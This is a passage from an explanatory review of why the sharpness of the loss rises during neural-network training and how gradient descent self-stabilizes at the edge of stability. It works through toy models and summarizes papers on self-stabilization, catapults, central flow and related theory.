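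$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and at $a=b=s$ its eigenvalues are $1-s^2$ and $3s^2-1$. The sharpness is whichever is larger.

| $s$ | Loss | Squared output-gradient norm, $2s^2$ | Sharpness, $\max(1-s^2,\ 3s^2-1)$ | Loss-gradient norm, $\sqrt{2}\,s(1-s^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.414 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
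| 0.58 | 0.220 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.707 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.065 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 1.62 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The squared output-gradient norm rises a hundredfold because the product $ab$ has to grow to fit the target, and the weights $a$ and $b$ are themselves the components of the output gradient. The sharpness dips before it rises. At first the output is wrong by almost 1, so the part of the Hessian that scales with the error is larger than the rest, but that part fades as the error shrinks. From $s = 0.707$ onward the sharpness is $3s^2-1$, which grows at the rate $6s^2(1-s^2)$ until the network fits the target. The loss-gradient norm doesn't track the sharpness, because it rises and then falls to zero.

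The early dip here may have a different cause from the dips in larger networks, where the Gauss-Newton matrix usually accounts for nearly all of the sharpness.

Whether the sharpness rises depends on where training starts. At $a=b=2$ the output is 4, which is too large, so training shrinks the weights and the sharpness falls from 11 to 2. If the target were 0, the output gradients could only shrink. The sharpness rises in the table because the network starts with small weights and its output has to grow.

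The example also shows that a rise doesn't imply a preference for sharp solutions. At any solution $ab=1$ the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$, which is at least 2, so the run in the table ended at the flattest solution available. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, make the same point more generally. They split the final sharpness into the minimum that any solution to the problem needs and an extra amount that depends on the training algorithm. A network that starts below the minimum has to sharpen whatever the algorithm prefers. (They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.)

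*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) provides another case where the two occur together. Its networks start from small weights and sharpen during training, though not necessarily at every step. Yoo and colleagues describe the paper's main result as an upper bound on the sharpness that gradient flow reaches.

### Growth of the output layer

In the two-weight network, $b$ acts as the output layer, and the curvature with respect to $a$ is $b^2$. Li, Wang and Li (2022) propose in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* that growth in the output-layer weights also drives sharpening in larger networks. Write the network as $f(x) = A^\top h(x)$, where $h(x)$ contains the features that the earlier layers compute and $A$ holds the output-layer weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the earlier layers' weights is proportional to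 $A$, so for given features, those layers' part of the Gauss-Newton matrix grows with $\|A\|^2$. In the networks they examined, this part was far larger than the part for $A$.

Under gradient flow the squared norm of $A$ obeys a simple equation. Let $F$ be the vector of the network's outputs on the $n$ training examples and $Y$ the vector of labels. With the loss $(z-y)^2$,

$$\frac{d\|A\|^2}{dt} = \frac{4}{n}\left(Y^\top F - \|F\|^2\right).$$

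With a single example and a label of 1, the bracket is $F - F^2$, which is positive for any output between 0 and 1. So the output layer grows while the output rises from zero to the label, and would shrink if the output overshot. With many examples, Li and colleagues show that the bracket stays positive if the outputs start at zero and the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel stay fixed or turn slowly. In that case, each component of the outputs rises toward its label without overshooting.

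In real networks, the link between $\|A\|$ and sharpness is a correlation. Li and colleagues tracked both in a two-layer linear network, a five-layer tanh network and a ResNet-18, where the two rose and fell together at most steps. The match was worse at the edge of stability. Over a longer stretch of the ResNet-18 run, the sharpness oscillated around $2/\eta$ while the norm of the output layer kept growing. Li and colleagues still regard the output layer as a major driver of sharpness, but say a complete explanation must include the other layers.

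The paper proves that, in two-layer linear networks with a very wide hidden layer, the sharpness increases at every step until either the error is small or the top eigenvalue reaches $1/\eta$. In these networks, the kernel is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by $\|A\|^2$ plus a constant, so the sharpness rises and falls with the norm of the output layer, $\|A\|$. The proof also assumes that the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix is at least twice the next one, and that the labels have a sizeable component along every direction of the data.

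The value $1/\eta$ is half the stability threshold, whereas in their experiments the sharpness rises to $2/\eta$. The theorem also doesn't estimate how far the sharpness would rise if nothing stopped it. Its requirement of extreme width is awkward too, because real networks tend to sharpen less as they get wider, at least with cross-entropy loss.

### Models that are quadratic in their weights

If a model is linear in its weights, its output gradients stay constant during training, so its sharpness under squared loss is constant too. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) studies the next simplest case, in which the output is a quadratic function of the weights. The two-weight network is one such model.

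Take a single output with error $z$ and loss $z^2/2$. Let $\omega_i$ be the eigenvalues of the output's second-derivative matrix, and let $J_i$ be the component of the output gradient along the matching eigenvector. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d(J_i^2)}{dt} = -2\,\omega_i\, z\, J_i^2.$$

If the output is too low, $z$ is negative, so the components with positive $\omega_i$ grow exponentially and those with negative $\omega_i$ shrink. Suppose there are two components, with $\omega_1 = 1$ and $\omega_2 = -1$, and both squared components equal 1. By the time the first squared component has doubled, the second has halved, so their sum has risen from 2 to 2.5. If the output were too high, the second would grow and the first would shrink, and the sum would still rise. An equal mix of positive and negative curvature therefore increases sharpness whatever the sign of the error. The sharpness of the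 two-weight network with $a=b$ could fall from its starting value of 2 because its whole output gradient is in one component.

Agarwala and colleagues then consider a large model with many outputs and random coefficients. They prove that at initialisation the top eigenvalue of the kernel has an expected rate of change of zero but a positive expected second derivative. The ratio of this second derivative to the eigenvalue equals the variance of the initial errors. So gradient descent has no bias toward sharper regions at the first instant, but it tends to develop one, and does so faster when the initial errors are larger.

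This suggests that sharpening doesn't need layers or activation functions, since a random quadratic model has neither. But the theorem describes only average behavior at the start of training, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration lasts long enough to raise the sharpness several hundredfold, as happens in standard image networks. It also concerns the kernel's eigenvalue, which matches the Hessian's only as the model approaches a stationary point.

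### Alignment between layers

Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, looked for the source of rising sharpness inside trained networks. They trained 368 fully connected networks, six layers deep and 512 units wide, on images, sentences, heart-rhythm recordings and a synthetic task with pictures of dice. They used a solver that follows gradient flow closely, which kept the runs away from the edge of stability. They saved the weights every 100 iterations and split the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix into factors.

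The first level has two factors: the average size of the output gradients, adjusted for the curvature of the loss, and the degree to which different examples share the same sharpest direction. Lowell and Kastner then split the size of the output gradients layer by layer. Each layer has a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the inputs to that layer's units changes the inputs to the next layer's units. An early layer's effect on the output depends on the product of all the later Jacobians. The size of that product depends on how much each Jacobian stretches vectors and whether the Jacobians stretch along matching directions.

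Suppose two Jacobians each stretch one direction by a factor of 3 and shrink the other to a tenth. If both stretch the same direction, their product stretches it by a factor of 9. If each stretches the direction that the other shrinks, the product scales every vector by 0.3. Sharpness involves the square of this factor, so rotating the matrices into alignment raises the square from 0.09 to 81 without changing the size of either matrix.

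Lowell and Kastner found that such rotations account for the rise in sharpness. As training went on, the layers aligned so that a change in a few directions near the input could cause a large change in the output.

The method does not justify the word "caused" in the title. The split is an identity, so it shows where the growth occurs but not what produces it. A causal test would be to prevent the layers from aligning and see whether the sharpness still rises. The experiments also cover only one type of network. Drawing on earlier work, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) suggest in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that the layers align because random layers scatter information, and adjacent layers have to line up for a useful signal to reach the output.

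### Features that pull in opposite directions

Rosenfeld and Risteski also argue that a small part of the training data accounts for much of the curvature. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and picked out the training images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the last step. These images tended to fall into pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. In one pair, the images had bright blue skies, with aeroplanes in one group and other objects in the other. In another, they had wheels and headlights, which both cars and trucks have. Raising the network's reliance on such a feature lowers the loss on one group and raises it on the other, so Rosenfeld and Risteski call these features opposing signals.

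A small example shows why this produces curvature. Let the weight $\theta$ control how strongly the network reads a sky as a sign of a plane, and let $k$ be the strength of the sky feature inside the network. Suppose half of the sky images have the target 1 and half have the target $-1$. Their average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(k\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(k\theta+1)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

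At $\theta=0$ the slopes of the two groups cancel, but their curvatures add up to $k^2$. If training doubles $k$, the total curvature quadruples.

Rosenfeld and Risteski reason that training would strengthen such a feature because a new network can't yet tell a bird from a plane but can easily detect a sky, so using the sky is the quickest way to lower the loss. Training suppresses random variation in the images, which doesn't help predict the labels, but keeps the sky, which does. As the network later amplifies subtler signals, it amplifies the sky as well.

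To test this, they passed a plain sky-coloured image through the ResNet-18 during training. The norm of its features grew rapidly at first, and then the predicted class began to oscillate between plane and other classes. They also trained a VGG-11 with steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow. In that run, the feature norms for opposing signals grew continuously, whereas at ordinary step sizes they slowly declined once oscillation began. The outlier groups had much larger gradients and curvatures than random training images.

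They saw the same pattern in other image networks, in Transformers trained on text and in small networks fitting one-dimensional functions. However, they sorted the images into groups by eye, didn't define "feature" or "outlier" exactly, and don't claim a complete explanation. Yoo and colleagues add that the study doesn't quantify how much sharpening these outliers produce.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, turned this idea into a model in which they could prove sharpening. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first varies a lot but is irrelevant, and the second varies little but equals the right answer. The network has one hidden unit and computes $\alpha(\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2)$. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances of the two inputs, the loss is

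$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1(\alpha\beta_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2(\alpha\beta_2-1)^2.$$

To fit the answer using the weak but useful input, the network has to bring $\alpha\beta_2$ up to 1, which usually means increasing $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ also multiplies the strong, irrelevant input, so increasing it makes the network sharper. The curvature along $\beta_1$ is $\lambda_1\alpha^2$. With $\lambda_1=100$, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.35 to 0.45 raises this curvature from about 12 to about 20, which is the stability threshold for $\eta = 0.1$.

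Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpness stays between $\lambda_1\alpha^2$ and $1.12\lambda_1\alpha^2$, and that $\alpha$ increases at every step until the run approaches the threshold. From a narrower set of starting points, they prove that the sharpness climbs past $2.37/\eta$ and then falls back. Unlike Li and colleagues, they need no assumptions about how the eigenvectors behave during training. But their starting points already have a sharpness of at least $1.1/\eta$, so the proof covers only the last part of the rise. They also have to clip $\beta_1$ (cap its size after each step) to rule out anomalous behaviour.

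### Why data, depth and width change the size of the rise

#### Data

Yoo and colleagues extend their two-layer bound to linear networks with $D$ layers of one unit each, which helps to explain why larger datasets produce more sharpening. The dominant term of the bound gives a predicted final sharpness of

$$\hat S_D = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{N}\,Q^{(D-1)/D}.$$

As before, $N$ is the number of examples, $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the inputs along their strongest direction, and $Q$ is the dataset difficulty. The factor containing $Q$ reflects how much the network has to amplify weak signals, and $\sigma_1^2/N$ measures how strongly that amplification affects the strongest input direction.

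Liu and colleagues' model is the two-layer case with two inputs. Since $Q=1$, the formula gives a final sharpness of $\lambda_1$, which is at least 100 and comes entirely from the irrelevant input. The two-weight network has a single data point with $x=y=1$, so the full bound gives exactly 2, the value in the table.

Larger datasets usually give the network more fine distinctions to learn. For CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, the average $Q$ was 0.22 with 100 images, 1.70 with 300 and 44.44 with 1,000. Lowell and Kastner found a related pattern in nonlinear networks, where the peak alignment between layers grew with dataset size, following a power law that explained between 74% and 98% of the variation.

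To test the formula beyond their model, Yoo and colleagues trained wider networks on 50 random subsets of the same size and compared the predicted and measured final sharpness. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on pictures of house numbers. The predictions were on a somewhat different scale from the measurements, so the formula is better at ranking datasets than at predicting their exact sharpness.

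#### Depth

Deeper networks usually sharpen more, and a chain of single weights shows why. Suppose the product of the weights must equal 8. With two equal weights, each is about 2.83, and the derivative of the output with respect to either weight is the other weight, so its square is 8. With three equal weights, each is 2, and the derivative with respect to any one is the product of the other two, so its square is $(2\times2)^2 = 16$. The sharpness is the sum of these squares over all the weights, which is 16 for two layers and 48 for three.

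If the product has to equal only 1/8, the effect of depth is reversed, and the sharpness is 0.25 for two layers and 0.19 for three. In the formula, depth raises the predicted sharpness when $Q$ is above 1 and lowers it when $Q$ is below 1. The average predictions of Yoo and colleagues for the cat and dog pictures show both effects:

| Training images | Average $Q$ | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
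|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

They also observed the reversal in trained networks, when they compared subsets of 100 and 300 images. This supports the model, because someone who knew only that deeper networks sharpen more would not have expected the reversal. Datasets of practical size have $Q$ well above 1, so the usual trend is the one to expect for them.

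Layer alignment gives a second reason for the effect of depth. Each extra layer adds another Jacobian to the product, and alignment there can further increase the output gradients.

#### Width

The effect of width depends on how the weights are scaled. Very wide networks hardly sharpen under the NTK parameterisation, because they can fit the data while each weight barely moves, which leaves the output gradients nearly constant.

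*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) compared this scaling with μP, which lets a network's internal features keep changing however wide the network is. With squared loss, sharpness rose more slowly in wider networks under the NTK parameterisation. Under μP it rose in much the same way at every width, although some dependence on width remained late in training. This suggests that width matters mainly because it can stop the features from changing.

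### How much theory explains so far

In the 2025 version of their paper on central flows, Cohen, Damian and colleagues wrote that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". The newer proofs explain it only in part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that sharpening has been proven in deep linear networks, but that there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks.

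The cause of rising sharpness is more likely to lie in the network, the loss and the data than in the details of the update rule. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, ten optimizers produced the same sharpness curve on a given architecture, but the curve was different for each of the three architectures.

Most of the accounts are compatible. Output-layer growth, layer alignment and opposing signals can all raise the output gradients in the same run, and the two-layer model of Liu and colleagues combines output-layer growth with opposing signals. But nobody has yet shown how much each contributes in a standard network. Sharpness can also rise because of the curvature of the loss function itself, as it does in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*. An explanation that covers both classification and regression will have to include both larger output gradients and the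 curvature of the loss.

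## What happens when sharpness reaches the stability limit?

Soon after the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, gradient descent on a real network starts to diverge, but the growing oscillation then pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, and training continues. If the loss were exactly its local quadratic approximation, gradient descent would keep diverging.

### One run across the threshold

Cohen and colleagues trained their small tanh network at $\eta = 0.01$, which puts the threshold at 200, and paused when the sharpness reached that value. They recorded the top eigenvector of the Hessian at that point, resumed training, and tracked how far the weights moved along it. The displacement switched sign from step to step and kept growing, as it does on a parabola that is too sharp for the step size. The loss continued to fall at first, because the oscillation was too small to affect it, but spiked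 about 215 steps after the crossing.

The factor $1 - \eta S$ explains the delay. At a sharpness of 202, each step multiplies the displacement by $-1.02$, so the oscillation takes 35 steps to double and about 350 to grow a thousandfold. A run can therefore be unstable for a long time before the instability is visible in the loss curve.

Classical theory doesn't predict what happens after the sharpness crosses the threshold. Cohen and colleagues followed the run for 1,000 steps after the crossing. The loss came back down and kept falling, with many small rises along the way, while the sharpness stayed near 200. This behavior is called the edge of stability. They saw it in all the architectures and tasks that they tried, at every step size large enough for the sharpness to reach the threshold. The sharpness hovered just above $2/\eta$ with squared loss and somewhat further above it with cross-entropy.

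When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ during the plateau, the sharpness at once began rising again. So the network had not finished sharpening, and something that depends on the step size was limiting the sharpness. They compare gradient descent in this regime to an algorithm that minimizes the loss subject to the constraint $S \le 2/\eta$. They also measured the next few eigenvalues of the Hessian, and each also rose and then levelled off near $2/\eta$.

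### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the restraining force in the third-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. Let $\bar w$ be the point around which the weights oscillate, $u$ the top eigenvector there, and $x$ the current displacement, so that $w = \bar w + xu$. The gradient at the displaced point is

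$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) = \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w) + O(x^3).$$

The term $xSu$ makes the weights overshoot as they move back across the valley. The next term is $\frac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S$, because $\nabla S = \nabla^3 L(u,u)$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step from the displaced point also moves down the gradient of the sharpness, with an effective step size of $\frac{1}{2}\eta x^2$.

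For example, suppose the loss in a valley that narrows in one direction is $\frac{1}{2}S(y)x^2$, where $x$ is the position across the valley and $y$ the position along it. On the floor, at $x=0$, the slope along $y$ is zero. Partway up a wall it is $\frac{1}{2}S'(y)x^2$, so the downhill direction points partly toward the wider end. This is true on both walls because $x^2$ is the same on either side. Over two steps, the movements across the valley nearly cancel, while the movements toward the wider end add up.

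The strength of this effect grows with the square of the oscillation, which makes the sharpness drop suddenly after a long slow rise. To describe the cycle, Damian and colleagues track $x$ together with $y$, which from here on stands for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Let $\alpha = -\langle\nabla L, \nabla S\rangle$ be the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, and let $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$. To leading order,

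$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right).$$

While $x$ is tiny, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step. Once $y$ is positive, the oscillation grows, and when $|x|$ passes $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ the sharpness starts to fall. It keeps falling until it is below the threshold, because the oscillation is still large. The oscillation shrinks only after that, which lets the sharpness rise again.

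For example, if $\eta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$, the two forces balance at $|x| = 0.01$. With almost no oscillation, the sharpness rises by 0.005 per step, but at $|x| = 0.02$ it falls by 0.015 per step. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, the solution to the smooth version of these equations follows the same loop forever. The loop is larger if the oscillation is smaller when the sharpness crosses the stability limit, because the sharpness then has more time to climb before the restraining force becomes significant.

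### What the self-stabilization theorem assumes

The derivation above drops many terms. Damian and colleagues also prove a theorem that keeps track of the errors. It compares gradient descent with a constrained path, on which each gradient step is followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$ and the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector. The theorem states that the weights follow this path plus a predictable oscillation, and that the oscillation raises the loss by about $x^2/\eta$. It needs these conditions:

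- Progressive sharpening continues along the constrained path, with the downhill direction substantially aligned with the direction of rising sharpness.
- Only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, with a clear gap below it.
- The third derivatives of the loss change slowly enough for the expansion to be accurate, and $\nabla S$ is about as large as those derivatives allow.
- In directions other than the top eigenvector, the relevant third-derivative and curvature terms are small, and the Hessian has no strongly negative eigenvalue.
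- The predicted oscillation doesn't become too small during the period that the theorem covers.

The theorem therefore explains why sharpness stops rising, but it assumes that sharpness rises in the first place. It also covers only a short stretch of training, on the order of $1/(\eta\sqrt{\alpha})$ steps, which is about 140 steps in the example above, up to a constant factor. Small oscillations around the balance point have a period of $2\pi/(\eta\sqrt{2\alpha})$ steps, or about 630 in the example, so the guarantee lasts for some fixed number of cycles, not for a whole training run.

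In experiments that went further than their proof, Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small Transformer on SST2, which contains film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. All three used squared loss. The predicted loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path matched the real runs, and gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss (the two-class version of cross-entropy), the condition on the third derivatives failed, and Damian and colleagues had to use a more general version of the equations.

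### The catapult effect

Cohen and colleagues describe a related effect, which Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020. If the sharpness at initialisation exceeds the threshold $2/\eta$, gradient descent becomes unstable, but instead of diverging it sometimes "catapults" into a region flat enough for the step size.

The two-weight network from the previous section can do this. Its output is $ab$ and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Suppose training starts at $a = 2.2$ and $b = 0.45$ with $\eta = 0.5$. This point is almost a solution, but its sharpness is about 5, which is above the threshold of 4.

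| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 0.43 | 0.0015 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 0.33 | 0.042 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 2.7 |
| End | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0 | 2.9 |

The loss rises almost ten-thousandfold before the run settles at a flatter solution. (The table leaves out the odd steps, on which the output is too high and the sharpness is greater, reaching 5.8 at step 11.) Write $e = ab - 1$ for the error. Each step changes $a^2+b^2$, which equals the sharpness at any solution, by

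$$-4\eta e \;-\; \eta e^2\left(4 - \eta(a^2+b^2)\right).$$

The first part changes sign with the error, which here happens at every step. The second part lowers $a^2+b^2$ when that sum is below $4/\eta$, which is 8 in this example. This part is negligible while the error is small, so the loss has to spike before the run can reach a flatter solution.

This run ends at the flatter solution because the gradient is zero there. A large network usually still has much to learn after a catapult, so its sharpness keeps rising, and Litman describes it as returning to $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one might view the edge of stability as an endless series of very small catapults. The comparison works best when a single eigenvalue is at the threshold.

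A catapult can also fail. Damian and colleagues reason that if the initial sharpness is far above the threshold, the weights may diverge before the restraining force can act, whereas a small excess leaves enough time for that force to work. They suggest this could plausibly explain why warmup, which starts with a small step size and gradually raises it, allows training with larger step sizes. Each small increase would make the run slightly unstable and lower its sharpness a little.

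*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proves that catapults occur in a classifier with three trainable parameters. The data are the points $-1$, 0 and 1, with the middle point in one class and the outer points in the other. For a range of starting weights and large enough constant step sizes $\eta$, the loss spikes to a height proportional to $\eta$ and becomes exponentially small within two to five updates. But the loss surface has a dead region, where both ReLU units output zero for all three points. If a step lands there, the weights can never leave, and the loss stays above 1.9.

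### The central flow

The cycles are hard to follow in detail over a whole run, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues study only the average path of the weights, with the oscillation smoothed out. They describe this path with the central flow, which is simplest when one eigenvalue is at the threshold.

Average the expanded gradient over the oscillation. The displacement $x$ averages to zero, so the term $xSu$ disappears, but $x^2$ does not average to zero. If $\sigma^2$ is its average, the smoothed path obeys

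$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],$$

where time is again the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness. By the chain rule, the sharpness along it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2.$$

The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues set the rate to zero and solve for the only unknown:

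$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

This is $2\alpha/\beta$, the square of the displacement at which the two forces balanced in the cycle equations. Substituting it into the flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\left[I - \frac{\nabla S\,\nabla S^\top}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right]\nabla L(w).$$

The bracket removes the part of the gradient along $\nabla S$, so the smoothed path goes downhill as directly as it can without changing the sharpness. Suppose there are two weights, the downhill direction is $-\nabla L = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the sharpness increases only along the first weight, with $\nabla S = (10, 0)$. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.12$, the penalty cancels the 0.6, and the weights move along $(0, 0.8)$. The loss falls at a rate of 0.64, compared with 1 under gradient flow.

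The formula applies only if gradient flow would raise the sharpness. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, the oscillation dies out, the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow, and the sharpness falls below the threshold.

The step size $\eta$ determines how far each step advances along the path the weights take. It also determines which path they take, because it sets the sharpness limit $2/\eta$. A larger step size covers more time per step but confines training to a smaller set of weights where the loss is flatter.

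#### Several eigenvalues at the threshold

Usually more than one eigenvalue reaches $2/\eta$. In one run, a small vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at $\eta = 0.01$, the top eigenvalue reached that value around step 2,900, the second around step 3,600, and a third later. The weights then oscillate in all of the corresponding directions at once. With $k$ such eigenvalues, the number of quantities that influence each other grows in proportion to $k^2$, and the motion is often chaotic.

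The average is still manageable. Cohen, Damian and colleagues replace $\sigma^2$ with a matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance of the oscillation, which records how strongly the weights oscillate in each direction and how those movements are related. The flow becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_w\langle H(w), \Sigma\rangle\right],$$

where $\langle H, \Sigma\rangle$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. They require that no eigenvalue rises above $2/\eta$, that the oscillation involves only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is at $2/\eta$, and that $\Sigma$ is a possible covariance matrix, with no negative variances. These requirements determine $\Sigma$ uniquely. The projected form carries over as well: the flow follows the negative gradient, minus whatever part would take it out of the region where $S \le 2/\eta$.

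Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, explains why sharpness fluctuates more when a second eigenvalue reaches the stability threshold. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, an oscillation of the right constant size can hold the sharpness steady. Holding two eigenvalues steady generally requires meeting three conditions, one for each direction and one for the coupling between them, but an oscillation in two directions has only two adjustable components. Because no constant oscillation can meet all three conditions, the components have to keep changing so that the conditions are met on average. In a fully connected network trained at $\eta = 0.03$, the fluctuations in sharpness died down while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew and persisted after the second reached it.

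#### How well it predicts real runs

In the vision Transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but kept getting further from gradient flow. The oscillation looked erratic, but its predicted variance matched the measured variance in each direction. This is a demanding test because $\Sigma$ was not fitted to the measured oscillations. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found similar agreement across several other architectures. Just after the sharpness first reaches the threshold, though, the central flow can briefly be further from gradient descent than gradient flow is, because the central flow applies the sharpness penalty immediately, while the real oscillation takes time to grow.

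The predictions get worse as the step size increases. Large loss spikes can make the flow inaccurate, and on some problems the neglected higher-order terms make $\Sigma$ slightly wrong, so errors accumulate over a long run. Both sources of error are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

The derivation is informal. It averages over "local" stretches of time without defining them exactly, and it takes the cap on sharpness from experiments instead of deriving it. The central flow's sharpness curve is flat by construction, so it isn't evidence for the theory. The evidence comes from the path of the weights and the size of the oscillation, which the construction doesn't fix.

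### Putting the central flow on firmer ground

Berthier looked for a setting in which gradient descent approaches the central flow. He fixes the step size $\eta$, because if it went to zero, the threshold would go to infinity and training would never reach it. He then writes the loss as $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ forms a steep valley, $h$ is a gentle slope along its floor, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The weights move on three timescales. They cross the valley at every step, the self-stabilization cycles last about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps, and the drift along the floor takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the cycles take on the order of 100 steps and the drift 10,000. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the drift becomes the central flow.

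Berthier's method matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder, so he presents the results as well-supported conjectures. He must also assume that the limiting path stays inside the stable region, and he gives an example in which it doesn't. If the loss has no slope across the valley, the displacement $x$ becomes exponentially small during the stable phase. Gradient descent then continues far past the threshold before the oscillation is large enough to matter. By then the restraining force is so strong that the run diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some small disturbance across the valley, such as noise, rounding errors or a slight slope.

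In his simplest example, a single parameter in the third-order terms determines whether the cycles shrink or grow over time. In real networks, the cycles always seem to shrink when one eigenvalue is at the threshold, and why they do is an open question.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, avoids imposing the cap. His model has three moving parts: the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size $x$. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, the direction turns toward the top eigenvector, and the size obeys

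$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x.$$

The sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ through the same feedback as in the cycle equations, although none of these equations forces it to stay there. In Marion's experiments, the model reproduced the overshoot and the fading cycles at the start of the edge of stability, which the central flow smooths away. It also suggested that starting with a larger oscillation could remedy the first loss spikes by making the restraining force act sooner, the opposite of what happens in Berthier's failure case. The derivation is heuristic here too.

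Marion considers an earlier model, the central flow, hard to simulate and analyse because of its constraint. He also finds that another earlier model, rod flow, which represents two successive iterates as the ends of a moving rod, misses self-stabilization at the onset. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, have since corrected what they call a subtle error in rod flow, and their new version tracks gradient descent through the onset. They also show that rod flow averages only over the step-to-step oscillation and keeps the slower cycles, while the central flow averages over both.

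### Why curvature averages $2/\eta$

Litman objects that self-stabilization is a local explanation. It describes how the sharpness regulates itself near $2/\eta$, but not why training should get there from an arbitrary start. He starts from a function of two successive iterates, which he calls the edge coupling:

$$A(w, v) = L(w) + L(v) - \frac{\|v - w\|^2}{2\eta}.$$

Holding $v$ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the gradient descent update from $w$ to $v$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the pairs in which each point leads to the other. For these pairs, gradient descent either stays at a single point or alternates between two points forever.

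Litman's main theorem follows from the exact formula for the change in loss over one step. Let $d_t$ be the step and $\tilde r_t$ the averaged curvature in its direction, and add the formula up over $K$ steps. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\|d_t\|^2\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \tilde r_t\right) = 2\left(L(w_0) - L(w_K)\right).$$

Divide by $E_K$, the sum of the squared step lengths. The average curvature, weighted by squared step length, is then

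$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2\left(L(w_0) - L(w_K)\right)}{E_K}.$$

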